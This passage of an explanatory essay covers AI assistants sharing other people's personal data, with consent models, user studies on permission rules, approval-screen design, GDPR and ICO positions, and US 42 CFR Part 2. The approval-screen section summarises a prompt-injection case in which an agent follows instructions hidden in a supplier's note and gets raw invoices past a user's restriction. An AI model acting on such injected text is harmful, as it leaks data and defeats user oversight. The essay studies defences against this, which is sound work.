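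Tom can avoid some of this by asking everyone on the trip whether there is anything the kitchen should know and whether his assistant may pass it on. Asking everyone doesn't single Maya out or expose Priya. But people must be able to reply privately, because anyone who says no in a meeting will attract attention. And if nine colleagues are happy for the assistant to handle their diets but Maya isn't, Tom can't treat their agreement as hers.

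Group consent is harder when nobody can separate one person's information from the rest. If Maya objects to an AI note-taker in a meeting, the others have to turn it off or hold that part of the discussion without her. Leaving it off until everyone has privately agreed would make it easier to object. A statement about one person can also affect others. If Maya is pregnant and the design team has only one other woman, saying "Someone on the design team is pregnant" may lead people to question them both.

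Another option is to rely on the source's word, as people often do, usually with good reason. If a colleague says, "Maya asked me to tell you she can't eat nuts", asking for written proof would be slow and slightly insulting. But the source may misremember the conditions for sharing, or may never have had permission to share. An assistant could reasonably accept a reported restriction but check a reported permission with the subject, because acting on a mistaken permission may reveal a secret, while a mistaken restriction can usually be corrected later. Safety information is an exception, since withholding information about an allergy can do more harm than sharing it.

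An assistant can also infer what people would normally accept. This is the only practical way to handle a paramedic's question about an unconscious guest, or the thousands of trivial messages that mention someone else. People don't want a consent request every time their name appears on a seating plan. But relying on what people normally accept can harm those in unusual circumstances, such as a guest hiding from a violent former partner, who could be in danger if the assistant reveals the name of the hotel. The norm can be unclear even in ordinary workplaces, as the disputed labels in *PiSAs* showed. If an assistant acts on an inferred norm, the permission record should show that nobody consented.

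Maya could instead publish standing preferences for other people's assistants to look up. She would decide once, before anyone had a deadline, and wouldn't need to know which assistants held her information. California's privacy regulations set a precedent on the web by requiring businesses to honour a browser signal that opts users out of the sale of their data. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, argues that more automation should help organisations pass people's consent choices, preferences and withdrawals along the supply chain. The ICO also lists "privacy management agents" among the promising uses of the technology.

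For this to work, Tom's assistant would have to identify the right Maya and find her preferences without revealing why it was looking. Requesting only her rules on pregnancy would reveal the secret to whoever ran the service, so the assistant should download all her rules. If only a few people publish a rule such as "don't share my health news with colleagues", the rule could also make others suspect that they have health news to hide. A protective default for everyone would hide who needed it.

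The last option is not to share. This requires no answer from anyone, and Tom can still share the information later if Maya agrees. But it can harm the person it is meant to protect, because a kitchen that doesn't know about Maya's allergy may serve her nuts. Sometimes it is enough to share the allergy without her name. The hotel could prepare a nut-free dish without knowing who will eat it, as long as Maya can tell the waiter at the table that the dish is for her.

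For this trip, Tom could do better than any of the five by sending every traveller the hotel's dietary form. Maya would decide what to tell the hotel and send it directly, so Tom's assistant would never need to handle it. That doesn't work for everything an assistant does, but an agent should check whether the subject can provide the information herself before working out whether it may share it for her.

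### How well people set permissions

Standing preferences and approval screens both depend on people making good decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 American adults with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and other everyday tasks. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested (overreach), such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

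One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions and felt similarly in control.

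The rules rarely allowed overreach on their own. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions during the day, when asked, and they often said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

The results for private messages are the most relevant to Maya because messages nearly always contain information about someone besides the user. The tasks in the study never required reading them. Among participants who approved every action separately, 12 of 34 let the assistant read them. In the group with standing rules, 19 of 35 allowed it, 17 when asked and two in advance. A "never" rule for private information would have prevented this without blocking anything useful, but only ten people chose it. Participants didn't know what would come up that day, so it was sensible to keep their options open, even though the result was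 poor.

Yan compared complete designs, so the study can't show why people with standing rules approved more. The participants also had nothing real to lose, and the four categories were broad. Yan suggests narrower rules based on recipient, purpose or type of data, and Maya's conditions already take this form. Her rule that the hotel may know about the allergy but colleagues may not would settle most cases without another question.

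### What an approval screen should show

If a decision does come back to a person, the approval screen has to give them enough information to make it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval screen that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

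Hossain and colleagues propose that the screen should:

- quote the user's original restriction word for word
- show the exact action, file and recipient, taken from a trusted log and not from the agent's description
- state in one sentence what the action would do, given what happened earlier
- link that sentence to the evidence, and show any gaps in it

They tested this design against three others with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restrictions:

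| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

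Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the new design reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, which contained the same facts. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so how the screen was organised may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen.

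The volunteers saw correct evidence, but a working system has to find that evidence itself. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files and messages each new file came from. When evidence is missing, it reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the rest would have reached the user without a warning.

Suppose Tom's assistant wants to send the group an itinerary with meal notes. A good approval screen would quote Maya's request that colleagues not be told, list the recipients, and link to her message about the pregnancy as the source of the notes, so that Tom could check. The design would have to change, because it quotes the restrictions of the user who is approving the action. It would need to label this restriction as Maya's and show it only to someone who is allowed to know what she told Tom. Otherwise,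 the warning would reveal her secret to Dan if he approved messages while Tom was on holiday.

### Why results from users apply only partly to subjects

The participants in Yan's study were protecting a simulated version of their own money, messages and reputation. Tom, by contrast, gets the convenience of a quick approval while Maya bears the harm if he is wrong. That might make him more careless, or he might take more care with a colleague's secret than with his own, but neither study tested this.

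Both studies also measured whether an action broke the user's own limits. By that standard, an assistant that emails the whole team about Maya's pregnancy because Tom, its user, told it to has not committed a violation. A study of the people whose information is shared would need to give them their own conditions and count violations of those conditions even when the user wanted the action.

Sending the same screens to subjects probably wouldn't work well. Maya knows better than Tom which facts could hurt her, but she knows much less about the task, so she might not be able to tell whether a hotel needs an answer. She would also get requests from other people's assistants. If 30 colleagues' assistants each asked her one question a week, she would face 30 decisions a week about work she wasn't doing. Users already approve too much when they supervise a single agent, and there is little reason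 to expect subjects to read more carefully.

### What European law requires

The GDPR gives subjects rights whether or not they use an agent. The United Kingdom has its own amended version. Article 2(2)(c) exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", which the regulation's introductory text describes as having no connection with a profession or business. Tom would probably be exempt if he were planning a holiday with friends, but he is organising a work trip, so his employer is probably the controller. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for it.

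The exemption has limits even outside work. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law with the same exemption, a Swedish church volunteer put details about her colleagues on a website, including one colleague's foot injury. The EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the details to an unlimited audience was not a household activity, and that the injury was health data. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that supply the means of processing, so the provider of Tom's assistant would still have duties when Tom used it for a holiday with friends.

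Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the employer holds Maya's information to arrange safe meals, it can't use that information to decide who gets the spring projects. For some new purposes, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. An agent that searches all its stored data for each task could easily skip this assessment.

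Consent is only one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The others are a contract with the subject, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests that the subject's own interests don't outweigh. An employer could probably rely on legitimate interests to give the hotel a list of guests' names. Health data must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9, such as the subject's explicit consent. Another condition allows disclosure to protect someone's life when the subject can't consent, which would cover the paramedic.

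Explicit consent is the most likely condition for Maya's allergy and pregnancy, and she has to give it herself. Priya and Tom can't consent for her, because that would require legal authority, such as a parent has for a young child. The list of foods may need the same protection, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact.

Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if an employee fears what will happen if she refuses her employer. The ICO similarly warns that, with agents, explicit consent will be difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. Letting Maya contact the hotel herself would give her that choice.

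Article 14 applies when an organisation gets personal data from someone other than the subject. The organisation must tell her who it is, what kinds of data it has, why it is using them and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them, where they came from, and what rights she has. It must do this within a reasonable period of at most a month, or sooner if it contacts her or passes the data to someone else before then. It need not tell her if, for example, she already has the information or telling her would take disproportionate effort.

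In Maya's case, the duties would work like this:

| Event | Who must tell Maya | When |
|---|---|---|
| Maya tells Tom, acting for their employer, about her allergy | The employer, under Article 13 | When it collects the information |
| Priya tells Tom that Maya is pregnant, and he puts it in the assistant | The employer, under Article 14 | Within a month, or by the time it first passes the information on |
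| Tom's assistant tells the hotel about the allergy | The hotel, under Article 14, unless Maya already knows the details | Within a month, or by its first contact with her or first onward disclosure |

The second notice would probably show that the news came from Priya. That is awkward for Priya, but it gives Maya a chance to object before more people find out. The duty to notify is still much weaker than a duty to ask, because an agent can use Maya's information for weeks before the notice is due. If the organisation has another legal basis, it may not need her consent.

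### What regulators have published about agents

Regulators are still working out how these duties apply to agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's January report is not formal guidance. But the report is clear that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information, and shouldn't give an agent access to data just because it might be useful later. If an agent might infer sensitive facts, the organisation needs either a legal basis for that or technical measures to prevent it. So Tom's employer couldn't excuse a disclosure by saying that the assistant had guessed Maya was pregnant.

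In May 2026, the ICO (2026) announced plans for dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27. In October it asked developers, organisations and experts to submit evidence by 20 November. The evidence will inform that guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The request doesn't create new binding rules, but when it opened, Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

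In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counted 30 requests for evidence, plus seven general questions. One of the requests is about summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did "and with whose data". Another is for real examples of how organisations decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. An audit trail organised by the person the data is about would especially help Maya, because Tom's employer could use it to tell her which messages had mentioned her.

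Such a trail would also be a new collection of sensitive information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* calls this a traceability paradox, because the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. The paper suggests keeping records in layers and giving each person access only to what they are entitled to see. Maya could then check the entries about her pregnancy without seeing Ravi's budget, and an engineer investigating a failed booking would see neither.

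### A law that makes consent travel

American law already requires a description of the patient's consent to accompany some medical information. The rule, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from federally assisted programmes that treat drug or alcohol problems, because patients might avoid treatment if they thought their records could reach an employer or the police. The current version dates from 2024, and organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026.

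A patient's written consent under section 2.31 contains most of a permission record:

| Permission record | What the written consent must include |
|---|---|
| Subject | The patient's name |
| Sender | The person or class of people who may disclose the information |
| Information | A specific and meaningful description of it |
| Recipients | The people, or class of people, who may receive it |
| Purpose | The reason for the disclosure |
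| Expiry | A date or event, though "none" is allowed for treatment, payment and healthcare operations |
| Other conditions | The right to withdraw consent, and how to do so |

The patient must also sign and date the consent. Under section 2.32, every disclosure made with this consent must include a notice that federal rules restrict further use. A long version explains the restrictions, and a short one reads "42 CFR part 2 prohibits unauthorized use or disclosure of these records." The 2024 version added a requirement to include a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope. A clinic that sends a patient's file to a housing charity with her agreement must therefore also show the charity what she agreed to.

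This is a sticky policy in paper form. No encryption stops the charity from photocopying the file, but the charity can't easily claim that it didn't know about the limits, and violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties. Some recipients also become legally bound by the restrictions on passing the record further once they have received the notice.

The 2024 version also made sharing within healthcare easier by letting a patient give one consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. Hospitals, insurers and others covered by HIPAA that receive records under this consent can generally pass them on under HIPAA's ordinary rules, except for use in legal proceedings against the patient. Doctors no longer have to ask for consent to each disclosure, but the patient has less control over who eventually sees the record. A separate exception lets a programme disclose records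 without consent in a medical emergency.

An agent handling these records would need to send the notice and the scope of consent with every disclosure that requires them. A connector could attach both automatically and block any file that lacks them. Summaries would need them too, because "in recovery, needs housing near the clinic" reveals the patient's treatment even without the original file. The system would also have to keep the notice separate from text that a model might shorten.

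Part 2 protects information because of the programme it came from, so the same fact can have much less protection when it comes from another source. If a colleague tells Tom over lunch about his own treatment for alcohol problems, Part 2 doesn't require Tom's assistant to attach a notice to that information. The colleague has to rely on whatever other law applies and on Tom remembering what he promised.
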